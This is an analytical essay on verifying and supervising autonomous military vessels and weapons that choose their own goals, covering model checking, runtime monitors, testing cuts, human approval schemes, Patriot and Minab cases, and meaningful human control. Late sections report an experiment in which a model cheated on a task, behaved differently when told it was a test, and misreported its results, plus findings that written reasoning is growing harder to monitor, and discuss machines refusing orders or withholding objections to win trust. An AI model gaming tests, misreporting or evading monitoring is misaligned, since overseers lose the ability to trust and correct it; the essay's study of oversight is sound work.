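A proof can cover every case that its assumptions allow, which sampling cannot do. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2016), the computer scientists Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues present their method for proving facts about agents with explicit goals.

One verification method depends on keeping a vehicle's decisions separate from its steering and sensing. Ordinary control software handles the engines and sensors. Another component turns sensor data into beliefs, such as "a boat is within 1,000 metres". A short program, the rational agent, uses these beliefs to choose goals and plans. A tool called a model checker explores how this program could run with every combination of beliefs it might receive, and looks for a run that breaks a stated rule.

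For the patrol vessel, one such rule could be

□(*G*(disable a boat) → *B*(the watch officer has authorized force)).

Here □ means "at every moment", *G* means that the agent has a goal, and *B* means that it has a belief. The formula means that the vessel never has the goal of disabling a boat unless it believes that the watch officer has authorized force. If the model checker finishes without finding an exception, the rule holds for every order of goals, including the 9.9 million sequences that testers could not try at sea. Engineers could check goal formation in the same way, for example by proving that the vessel never drops "protect the convoy" unless it believes that the convoy is through the strait or that an officer has released it.

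The proof covers only the agent's choices. It assumes that the rest of the software passes on beliefs in the expected form and carries out the agent's decisions. It does not show that the beliefs are true. A forged message could give the agent a false belief that it had permission to fire, and the vessel would then fire without breaking the rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues accept this limit because nobody can fully model the outside world, but the agent's program is small enough to examine completely. Other methods, mostly testing, have to cover the sensors and controls.

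The number of cases to check is a problem even when only the agent is being verified. Each additional independent yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations, so 20 beliefs give more than a million at every step. Engineers therefore leave out combinations they consider impossible, and the proof depends on those combinations actually being impossible.

The method does not transfer to a policy trained by reward, because such a policy has no separate store of beliefs and goals that engineers could write rules about. Researchers can prove some facts about small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved what networks of 300 neurons each, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, would advise for given ranges of distance, angle and speed. But "the vessel is not trying to clear the fishing grounds" cannot be expressed as a range of sensor readings, and large language models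 are many millions of times bigger than those networks. Retraining also changes the numbers inside a network, so engineers would have to redo the proof.

A language model can still be useful in a system where only some properties are proved. It could suggest goals to a rational agent that accepts only goals on an approved list, and engineers could prove that the agent never accepts any others. This would guarantee that the vessel adopts only approved goals, but not that the model suggests the right one at the right time.

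### The X-62A and its safety envelope

Runtime assurance avoids the need to prove anything about complex software. A simple, trusted monitor checks what the vehicle is doing and takes over when the complex controller is about to take it outside a safe envelope. One example is the X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew DARPA's AI dogfights. In those fights the aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place.

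The aircraft also has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. Engineers proved it in the late 1990s, and its core stayed the same when the aircraft received new computers for machine learning in 2022, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. The team could therefore keep changing the flight-critical software while a system they already trusted enforced the limits, which is the main attraction of runtime assurance.

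A newer filter, Guardrails, uses control barrier functions, which correct a command before the aircraft reaches a limit. Engineers define a function *h* that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then makes the smallest change to each command that keeps

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The closer the vehicle gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. For the patrol vessel, *h* could be its distance from forbidden waters. With *α* = 0.01 per second, the vessel could approach them at 10 metres per second from 1,000 metres away, but at only 1 metre per second from 100 metres. This simple version ignores momentum, which a filter for a real ship would have to include.

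*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that Guardrails passed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot flying. The pilot tried to break the limits in some of them, so the tests are more informative than 14 ordinary flights. By the rule of three alone, 14 successes would prove little. The mathematics behind the filter is a separate reason to trust it, as long as the model of the aircraft is accurate.

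The X-62A is still a poor substitute for a battlefield. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it does not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. A machine is most likely to need a new goal under these conditions. The dogfights showed that a monitor can keep a learned pilot within physical limits while it pursues a goal that people chose.

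Whether a monitor could control a machine that chose its own goals depends on what it can measure.

| What the commander wants to limit | What the monitor could check | How well this works |
|---|---|---|
| Where the vessel goes | Position against a chart | Well, if navigation is reliable |
| How fast it approaches a boat | Range and closing speed | Well |
| When it fires | An electronic lock and an officer's code | Well, if nobody can forge the code |
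| How long it leaves the convoy | Time and distance off station | Fairly well, but a good reason to leave looks the same as a bad one |
| Whether it harasses fishermen | Number and length of approaches | Only roughly |
| Why it is there | Nothing directly measurable | Not at all |

Suppose the vessel waits 1,000 metres from a fishing boat for ten minutes. It might be trying to identify the boat or to make the crew leave, and its position and speed would be the same in both cases. The monitor could read the goal from the software's record, but it would then rely on the component it is supposed to check. Limiting the total time the vessel can spend near fishing boats would reduce the harm from a bad goal, but it would also stop some useful investigations.

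The monitor also needs a safe action to take when it takes control. An aircraft can return to level flight at a safe height, but a patrol vessel that has chosen the wrong task has no equally safe option, because stopping leaves the convoy unprotected and returning to station might give up the only view of an attacker. The commander would have to choose a fallback for each stage of the mission before it starts.

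### Fewer testers, more systems

All these methods need experts, and the Pentagon now has fewer independent testers. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, and the directive makes it responsible for operational test standards for autonomous weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its workforce and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law.

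The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the test office's authorized civilian posts by division in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). They add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher number before the cuts, 126.

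The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of that drop was harmless, because some programs had finished testing and the military had cancelled or merged others. But the remaining staff told GAO that they were each handling more programs, or programs outside their expertise. They also worried that the services would use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for new weapons, to avoid some tests. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News. The reorganization had also closed the directorate for emerging technologies and left gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. Those gaps matter especially for machines that set their own goals, because jamming is the strongest reason for letting them do so.

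GAO identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not report a case in which this had happened. Section 3 also still applies to weapons that the office does not oversee, and the services have their own testers. But former Pentagon acquisition chief William LaPlante said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the Air Force's test centre may not have the influence to get problems fixed.

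Hegseth defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is a serious argument, because troops who wait years for a perfect weapon also face danger. It is more convincing for a drone with a fixed goal, because its users will quickly notice if it misses. A bad choice of goal is easier to overlook, so early fielding will reveal it only if someone records and reviews what the machine chose to do.

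A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), suggests that such monitoring is patchy. It examined how DoD applies its principles for responsible AI. Officials answered questions about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that officials for three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, and officials for four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Officials for six had identified risks in operational use, which is arguably a good sign because it shows that those projects had been checked for risks.

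GAO cautioned that ten projects can't represent DoD's 378 or more, and the survey took place in the summer of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Some of the projects were also at an early stage. These limits give less reason to doubt the staffing figures. The division that promotes responsible AI across the department had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest.

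NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national-security AI. It called for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. Two White House officials will review the methods, which will be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn whether they cover goal formation.

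The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those "outside intended operating conditions". Testers could use this definition to justify trials in which the original goal no longer makes sense, such as one where a convoy turns back halfway. Such trials would test goal formation better than repeating the planned mission in worse weather. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and calls for standard methods and independent evaluation.

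Speed could undermine these plans. In a letter of 12 June, a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how DoD would limit the risks if the new directive shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). To speed up testing without reducing it, GAO recommended in December 2025 that DoD involve testers earlier and test repeatedly during development, using digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system updated with data from the real one. DoD fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. Repeated testing suits software whose goals change, but tests using a digital twin of a patrol vessel would still need to simulate fishermen realistically.

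### Certifying goals or certifying the process

Officials approving a goal-forming weapon can certify a fixed set of goals or approve the process by which the machine generates goals. With a fixed set, testers can try each goal, check the transitions between goals and prove that the machine never adopts any other. But the machine may meet a situation in which every goal on the list is wrong. Vague goals such as "respond to threats" would also leave the real choice to uncertified software.

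Approving the process a machine uses to set its goals, rather than a list of permitted goals, is closer to how armies treat lieutenants, and it could cover surprises that no list would include. However, a lieutenant's record in exercises is useful because the same person, with much the same character, goes to war. A language model may be replaced by a different version next month, and a trained policy that scored well in tests may have learned to produce what graders reward.

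The evidence favours giving armed machines a fixed set of goals, but the set can be large. Designers could let the machine build goals from approved parts. Six permitted actions, eight kinds of contact and five areas would give 240 goals, such as "identify a fast boat in the northern channel". A simulator could run through all 57,360 possible switches from one goal to another in a day, even at one second each. A model checker could confirm that the machine accepts no goal outside the 240. If the planner produced a different goal, the machine would have to ask a person or, if it had no communications link, continue with the best approved goal.

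This would not stop the vessel from clearing the fishing grounds through a series of warnings, each of them permitted. Testers would also need trials lasting days instead of minutes, in which officers judged the overall pattern of the vessel's behaviour. Such trials are expensive, so there would be few of them, and under the rule of three testers could draw only modest conclusions from the results.

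Approving the process makes more sense for unarmed machines, because a poor choice usually loses only time or equipment. If a survey vehicle follows the wrong object for an hour, it wastes some battery, and its operators can learn from the log. This looser approach is much harder to justify if the vehicle sends target positions to armed ships. In that case, officials should test the vehicle and the ships together.

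## Supervising a machine's goals during a mission

Even after thorough testing, the patrol vessel may choose a goal at sea that its commander would have rejected. A watch officer could approve each new goal before the vessel acts on it, or the vessel could go ahead unless the officer objects within a set time. Alternatively, the commander could set limits before the mission and review the vessel's choices afterwards.

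Suppose the four fast boats will reach the convoy in 12 minutes, and the software proposes that the vessel leave its station and identify them. The officer needs two minutes to understand and decide on a proposed goal, and a message takes ten seconds each way. These timings are invented.

| | Approval | Veto | Bounds and later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vessel leaves its station** | After 2 minutes 20 seconds, if the officer agrees | After 90 seconds, unless the officer objects | Within 5 seconds |
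| **Information people need** | The goal, the reasons for it, the alternatives and what the vessel will stop doing | The same, in a form the officer can grasp quickly | Likely situations beforehand, a full record afterwards |
| **Time for a human decision** | Several minutes | About 70 seconds | Hours, but only before and after the mission |
| **If the link fails** | The goal stays pending | Silence may mean consent or a lost message | The vessel continues until its permission expires |

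### Approving each goal

With one vessel, approval takes little time. The officer's answer arrives when the boats are still more than nine minutes away. But if the screen shows only "Identify the boats?", the officer may not realize that the vessel will leave one side of the convoy unguarded.

Approval becomes much slower when one officer supervises several vessels. If *n* vessels each send a request every *T* minutes on average, and the officer takes *s* minutes to decide each one, the officer is busy for a fraction *ρ* = *ns*/*T* of the time. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait before the officer starts on one is *ρs*/[2(1 − *ρ*)]. If each vessel sends a request every 15 minutes on average, the waits are as follows.

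| Vessels | Officer's time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 40 seconds |
| 6 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 7 | 93% | 14 minutes |

The seventh vessel adds ten minutes to the average wait, making it longer than the boats need to reach the convoy. Software could put urgent requests first, but it would then determine which goals the officer reviews in time. The officer could also clear the queue by spending 20 seconds on each request, and the log would still record human approval of every goal.

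### Objecting within a time limit

With a veto, the officer does not have to answer routine proposals. The vessel announces that it will investigate the boats in 90 seconds, and the officer does nothing if the plan seems sensible. However, message delays leave only 70 seconds for a decision that takes two minutes. A "wait" button would help in doubtful cases, because it would stop the countdown and require the officer's approval before the vessel could proceed.

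A busy officer's silence also counts as consent. If six vessels produce a four-minute queue, many of the 90-second windows will close before the officer has read the proposal. The force will have delegated those goals without anyone deciding to. To prevent this, the software could record whether the officer opened each proposal and start requiring approval when too many go unread.

A veto suits goals whose first steps are easy to undo, such as moving a vessel, but not goals that begin with a warning shot. If an objection arrives three minutes after a vessel sets off at 10 metres per second, the vessel has travelled 1.8 kilometres and can turn back.

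### Setting bounds and reviewing afterwards

Bounds let the vessel respond at once. The commander might allow it to investigate, warn or shield if it stays within two nautical miles of the convoy and returns to its station within 20 minutes. The commander can spend hours setting these bounds, but has to imagine the situations in which they will apply.

Reviewing the results takes a lot of work. If 30 vessels each make 20 significant choices a day, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each choice needs 20 hours. If the reviewer instead checks a random 60 of the 600 choices, and six of the 600 were bad, the chance of finding even one bad choice is about 47%. It would be better to start with choices that brought a vessel close to people or led to a request to fire.

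A force could use all three arrangements on the same vessel. The vessel could call for help within preset bounds, leave its station to investigate unless a person vetoed it, and block or drive off a boat only with a person's approval. This would match the earlier proposal to put only provocative goals in the rules of engagement.

### When the link fails

If a goal needs approval, the vessel should treat an unanswered request as a refusal. Jamming could then stop the vessel from investigating, so the commander has to decide beforehand which goals are essential to the convoy.

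If the vessel can pursue a goal unless an officer vetoes it, it can't distinguish an officer who agrees from one whose objection never arrived. If the link loses one message in five, sending the objection three times reduces the chance of losing all three to 0.8%. This assumes that losses are independent, but a jammer can block every copy. A safer design would start the veto period only after the officer's console confirms that the proposal has arrived, and would require a fresh connection check before the vessel acts. Unless both safeguards are in place, the goal should need an officer's approval.

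Preset bounds work best when operators have no communications link to the machine, but they can become outdated. For example, a vessel may keep investigating fishing boats after diplomats have promised the coastal state that the investigations will stop.

Under all three arrangements, when the vessel loses contact, it should pursue only goals it could have pursued without asking while in contact. Otherwise, training could reward it for lingering where reception is poor. This rule will sometimes prevent a useful response, but the commander can limit this problem by authorizing essential goals in advance, to apply whether or not the link works.

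The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits that clause and mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still largely rules out selecting new targets, but neither version specifies which goals a machine may adopt when out of contact.

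### Recording where a goal came from

The supervisor needs to know why the vessel chose a goal. Goal provenance is the record of the data and commitments that led to a goal. Commitments are the goals and constraints the machine had already accepted. An invented record for the patrol vessel might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The boats are identified |
| Higher goal | "Protect the convoy", which the commander ordered at 06:00 |
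| New data | Four radar contacts at 14:02, with no transponder signals |
| Older data | A list of local fishing boats, 14 months old |
| Explanation | Unidentified, possibly hostile |
| Constraints | Stay 1,000 metres from the boats; return within 20 minutes |
| Best alternative | Move between the boats and the convoy |
| Authority | Permitted without asking until 16:00 |

The officer can see that the software used an old list and can ask the harbour authority for a newer one. If the list turns out to be wrong, the software can find and re-evaluate every current goal that depends on it. A good record would also show when two reports come from the same sensor, since the officer might otherwise take the second as confirmation of the first.

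The directive requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. This supports keeping records of how a weapon chose its goals, but the directive does not explicitly require them.

Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) researchers have worked on a related display for their squad robot. It shows the robot's status, the reasons for its current task and its forecasts of what will happen next. The display would help a supervisor as long as the software gets accurate information. In one test of NRL's underwater vehicle, low-level software misjudged the vehicle's motion. The vehicle strayed well off course, but the goal-reasoning agent received no report of this. A provenance record based on the agent's data would have contained the same mistake.

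### Machines that question orders

The same research group has studied "rebel agents", which can object to a goal or reject it. A machine might do so because it has information its operator lacks, because the order conflicts with a moral rule in its software, or because the task is beyond its abilities. The researchers planned to start with cases where the operator can't see all the machine's sensor data. The machine might then propose another goal and explain why.

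If the watch officer orders the patrol vessel to fire on a boat just after the vessel's camera has shown children aboard, an objection from the vessel would be a safeguard. But if the officer orders the vessel to break off a pursuit and it refuses because it predicts an attack, the officer loses control when it is most needed.

Even objections to firing can be wrong. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders to fire are mistaken, and the vessel objects to 90% of the mistaken orders and 5% of the sound ones. It will raise about 59 objections, of which only nine are correct. If the officer can review each objection in 20 seconds, the delay may be worth accepting to catch those nine mistakes. If the officer cannot overrule the vessel, it will block about 50 sound orders, some of them needed to save lives. An enemy could also learn to trigger objections by making attack boats look like fishing boats.

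The best compromise is to let the vessel question any order but require it to obey an order to stop, hold fire or return control. An officer should normally be able to overrule an objection to firing after seeing the evidence. Overriding a hard prohibition, such as a ban on attacking a marked hospital ship, could require a second officer's approval. This would be slower, and officers who see many false objections may start overruling them by habit.

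The NRL group has also developed agents that estimate how much their operators trust them and adjust their behaviour to increase that trust. Early tests used limited simulations and agents with fixed goals. If such an agent could also object, it might learn that operators trust it more when it stays quiet, and withhold its objections.

### Patriot crews and automation bias

All these arrangements depend on how well people judge a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice even when there is good reason to doubt it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft and could revise their answers after getting advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

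People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers trust a machine too much, although the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers.

Trained soldiers made a similar mistake in 2003. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system can work semi-automatically, with a person ordering each launch, or automatically, firing unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, according to the US Army. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery but hurt nobody.

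The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The official summary is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery's crew had followed their rules for self-defence. He said the accident had no single cause, but that one factor was a failure in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

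The computer's criteria for recognizing such missiles covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. In the findings reproduced in the forum post *Gulf Tornado BOI Published*, it also criticized the rules of engagement and examined the crews' training to react quickly and fire early. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

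FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was also operating in "autonomous mode". In air defence, this means that a unit is working without direction from its headquarters, not that its computer makes every decision. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, a form of link loss that left the supervising crew with a poorer picture of the airspace.

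An Army briefing later recommended operating Patriots manually and making every effort to avoid autonomous units, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, examined the three incidents and concluded that Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the inability to combine data from different sensors.

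A human crew decided to fire on the Tornado, so more human involvement alone would not have saved it. The crew needed better information or a reason to wait. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In a CNAS (2017) paper, a psychologist who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s wrote that the human side of automation is often the hardest to get right.

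The wrong classification turned an ordinary air-defence watch into an act of self-defence. A wrong explanation can trigger a listed goal in goal-driven autonomy in much the same way, although Patriot did not form goals in the sense used here. A watch officer with a minute to judge the patrol vessel's explanation would be in a similar position to the Patriot crew.

### The strike on the school in Minab

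On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts differ slightly.

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, or about one every 86 seconds, and the total reached 13,000 within a month. This rate does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school, because many people can review targets at once and staffs can prepare targets before a war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check the material.

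Several news outlets have cited US officials as confirming US involvement in the strike. Officials reportedly attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military's intelligence record did not reflect the change. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian Schoolchildren* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

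Accounts differ on how much the software contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision. His view is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since a person can approve a machine's recommendation.

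As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published findings that could settle the matter. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

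There is no public evidence that Maven set its own goal, so Minab is mainly a case about supervising how targets are chosen. If the reports of an outdated record are correct, a final human decision offered little protection unless the reviewer could see how old the record was and had time to check it. A provenance record could have shown the age of the information, but someone would still have had to act on that warning.

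The war also shows how a force can supervise its choice of targets without checking whether hitting them serves its goals. Feldstein said that commanders were using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. An officer who approves each target may never have to decide whether hitting more of them serves the war's purpose.

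Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards, whoever made the decision. That is a good argument for reviewing every mission, even when a person approved each step.

### Reading a model's reasons

An officer could try to learn a language model's goals by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This text is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model will do, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute has also found that models often suspect they are being tested. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening,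 some faster than expected.

OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI paper, gives two possible reasons. Better initial training helps models solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

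One small experiment shows why both findings matter to a commander. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a test of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the rates were 57% and 53%. The model also misreported numbers in its own code so convincingly that peralice at first blamed the grading software. The result comes from a few days' work, mostly on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

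A commander should therefore treat a model's explanation of its goal as a claim to check. A log of the data that reached the model is more reliable if it is kept by ordinary code outside the model, but it does not show which data the model used. Suppose the patrol vessel's planner writes that it approached the boats because they had no transponders. Engineers could rerun the decision 100 times with the original data and 100 times with transponder signals added. If the planner chooses to approach in 90 runs without the signals and 88 runs with them, the missing signals probably had little to do with its decision.

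Such reruns are useful after a mission, but a model might detect that they are tests and behave differently. They also take time that an officer facing fast boats may not have. During the mission, the officer can rely more on limits that do not depend on the explanation, such as how close the vessel may go and how long it may stay.

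## Meaningful human control and the international talks

Limits on distance and time can keep a patrol vessel from causing an incident even when the watch officer does not know why the vessel chose its task. Governments disagree about whether such limits are enough for a person to be in control. Many want every weapon to stay under "meaningful human control", which means that people keep real control over the use of force. Campaigners developed this standard for machines that choose targets, and it needs some adapting for machines that choose goals.

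### From a campaign paper to a diplomatic standard

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to check the legality of new weapons. In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for such control over individual attacks. Diplomats were using the term within about a year, when UN talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva.

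Richard Moyes of Article 36 later explained "meaningful human control" with two cases. Almost everyone rejects a machine that uses force with no human control. But a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control either, and "meaningful" stands for whatever that person lacks.

Moyes listed four elements of meaningful human control in 2016. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the technology, the context and the outcome sought. They need time to judge and intervene, and somebody must be accountable. Moyes seems to have assumed that people would choose the outcome, or goal, but a watch officer also needs accurate information about a goal that the vessel has set for itself.

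### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

The United States uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard in DoD Directive 3000.09. It defended this choice in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks. An operator can control every function of a weapon and still approve each strike by reflex, with very little judgment, while a commander can exercise judgment in launching a missile that nobody can steer afterwards. The paper also argued that no fixed level of human involvement suits every weapon, and that automation can help a weapon carry out its commander's intentions more accurately.

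The point about reflexive approval is sound, but Moyes's fire-button case shows the same thing. The disagreement is over whether there is a minimum level of human control. "Meaningful" implies that some weapons leave people too little control to be acceptable, whereas "appropriate" lets each force decide how much is enough. Neither phrase covers goals, because Article 36 was writing about attacks and the United States about the use of force.

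### Tracking and tracing

In a 2018 article, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to specify what meaningful human control requires. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to whole systems of people, machines and procedures, which have to meet two conditions.

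*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. People must also be able to demonstrate and verify this response.

*Tracing* requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

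Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon, and having a person fire it does not guarantee that either condition is met. In 2003, a human crew decided to fire the Patriot missile that destroyed a British Tornado. The aircraft was friendly, which was a decisive reason not to fire, but the combination of crew, software and identification equipment did not respond to that reason.

In a 2020 paper on cars that switch between human and automatic driving, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ranked reasons by how close they are to the action. An intention to brake now is close, while a plan to be home by six is more distant. If the watch officer orders the patrol vessel to inspect four unidentified boats, the vessel's approach can track the officer's immediate intention. If the vessel decides by itself to inspect them, nobody has that intention, so its approach can track only more distant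 reasons, such as the convoy's safety, the wish to avoid a fight and the law. The vessel then has to infer what these reasons require at that moment.

Reasons other than the commander's also matter to the tracking condition. If a commander wanted to drive fishermen off their grounds out of spite, a vessel that did so would fully carry out his intent but still fail the condition.

### Whether an adaptive machine is under better control

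A machine that adapts its goals to the commander's intent might meet the tracking condition better than one with fixed goals, but fail the tracing condition.

Suppose a tanker's engine fails halfway through the strait and the other merchant ships sail on. A rigid vessel, whose goal is to hold station beside the convoy, leaves with them. An adaptive vessel stays with the tanker because it infers from the commander's intent that the tanker has to get through as well, and so it responds to something the commander cared about that the rigid vessel missed.

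However, one good choice does not establish tracking. The vessel might have stayed because its training rewarded it for being near large ships. Engineers could test this by changing one fact at a time in a simulator. In this invented example, they run 100 pairs of trials in which a relevant fact differs, such as whether a warship has already taken charge of the tanker. The vessel changes its goal in 85 pairs. They then run 100 pairs in which only the tanker's name differs, and it changes its goal in 30. The first result suggests that the vessel responds to relevant facts, but the second shows that it also responds to a name that should make no difference. A reward-seeking model could do well on both tests and still be responding to its prediction of what the testers want.

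The rigid vessel may also be part of a system that tracks well, because an officer with a working link can see the drifting tanker and order the vessel back. The adaptive vessel's advantage therefore matters most when the link is down or the officer is busy, which is also when nobody can check its reasoning.

Perhaps nobody satisfies the tracing condition if the commander knows the strait but little about the language model aboard, and the model's developers know the model but not the strait. But tracing does not require anyone to foresee each subgoal. A colonel can't predict that a lieutenant will abandon a bridge, but understands what lieutenants can do and what may follow. A commander who had trained with an adaptive vessel and knew the list of goals it could adopt would be in a similar position.

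| How the vessel gets its goals | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | Poor when events change, unless an officer steps in | Good, because people can learn what it does |
| Goals from an approved list | Good in situations the list covers | Good, if the commander knows the list |
| Open-ended goals from a language model | Possibly the best, but hard to verify | Poor, unless someone understands its limits |
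| No explicit goals, only a policy trained by reward | Uncertain outside its training conditions | Poor, because nobody can read its goals |

The claim is about half right. Adaptation can improve tracking, but it does not necessarily do so. The threat to tracing comes less from adaptation itself than from goals without limits and models that engineers replace every few months. Tracing also has a weakness, because it is enough to be "in a position to understand", and a force could try to satisfy that by giving an officer a long manual. Whether that officer would be criminally liable is a separate question.

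### Three national definitions that mention goals

Britain, France and China have each described autonomous weapons in terms that go beyond selecting targets.

British doctrine from 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The 2017 edition, which dealt with unmanned aircraft, kept that wording. Such a system would use its understanding to bring about a desired state, choosing among courses of action without depending on human oversight. This description nearly fits a subordinate under mission command. The doctrine classed a weapon that found its own targets by following fixed rules as "automated".

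In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised this definition as out of step with those of most other governments. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and setting a weapon's parameters beforehand can count as that involvement. In 2023 the government told another Lords committee that it had no operative definition of an autonomous weapon system. Britain had in effect moved from a test based on a machine's goals to one based on whether it selects and attacks targets. The new test covers existing weapons, but it no longer singles out machines that interpret their commander's intent.

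France's position does address goals. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee said France should not use fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under conditions. A fully autonomous weapon can change its own operating rules beyond a set framework and can decide on actions without a human commander's assessment of the situation. In later statements to the UN, France also mentioned systems that set their own objectives or change their mission framework without human validation. By this standard, the patrol vessel may choose between warning and shielding if its framework allows both, but it may not decide to disable a launch site on the coast.

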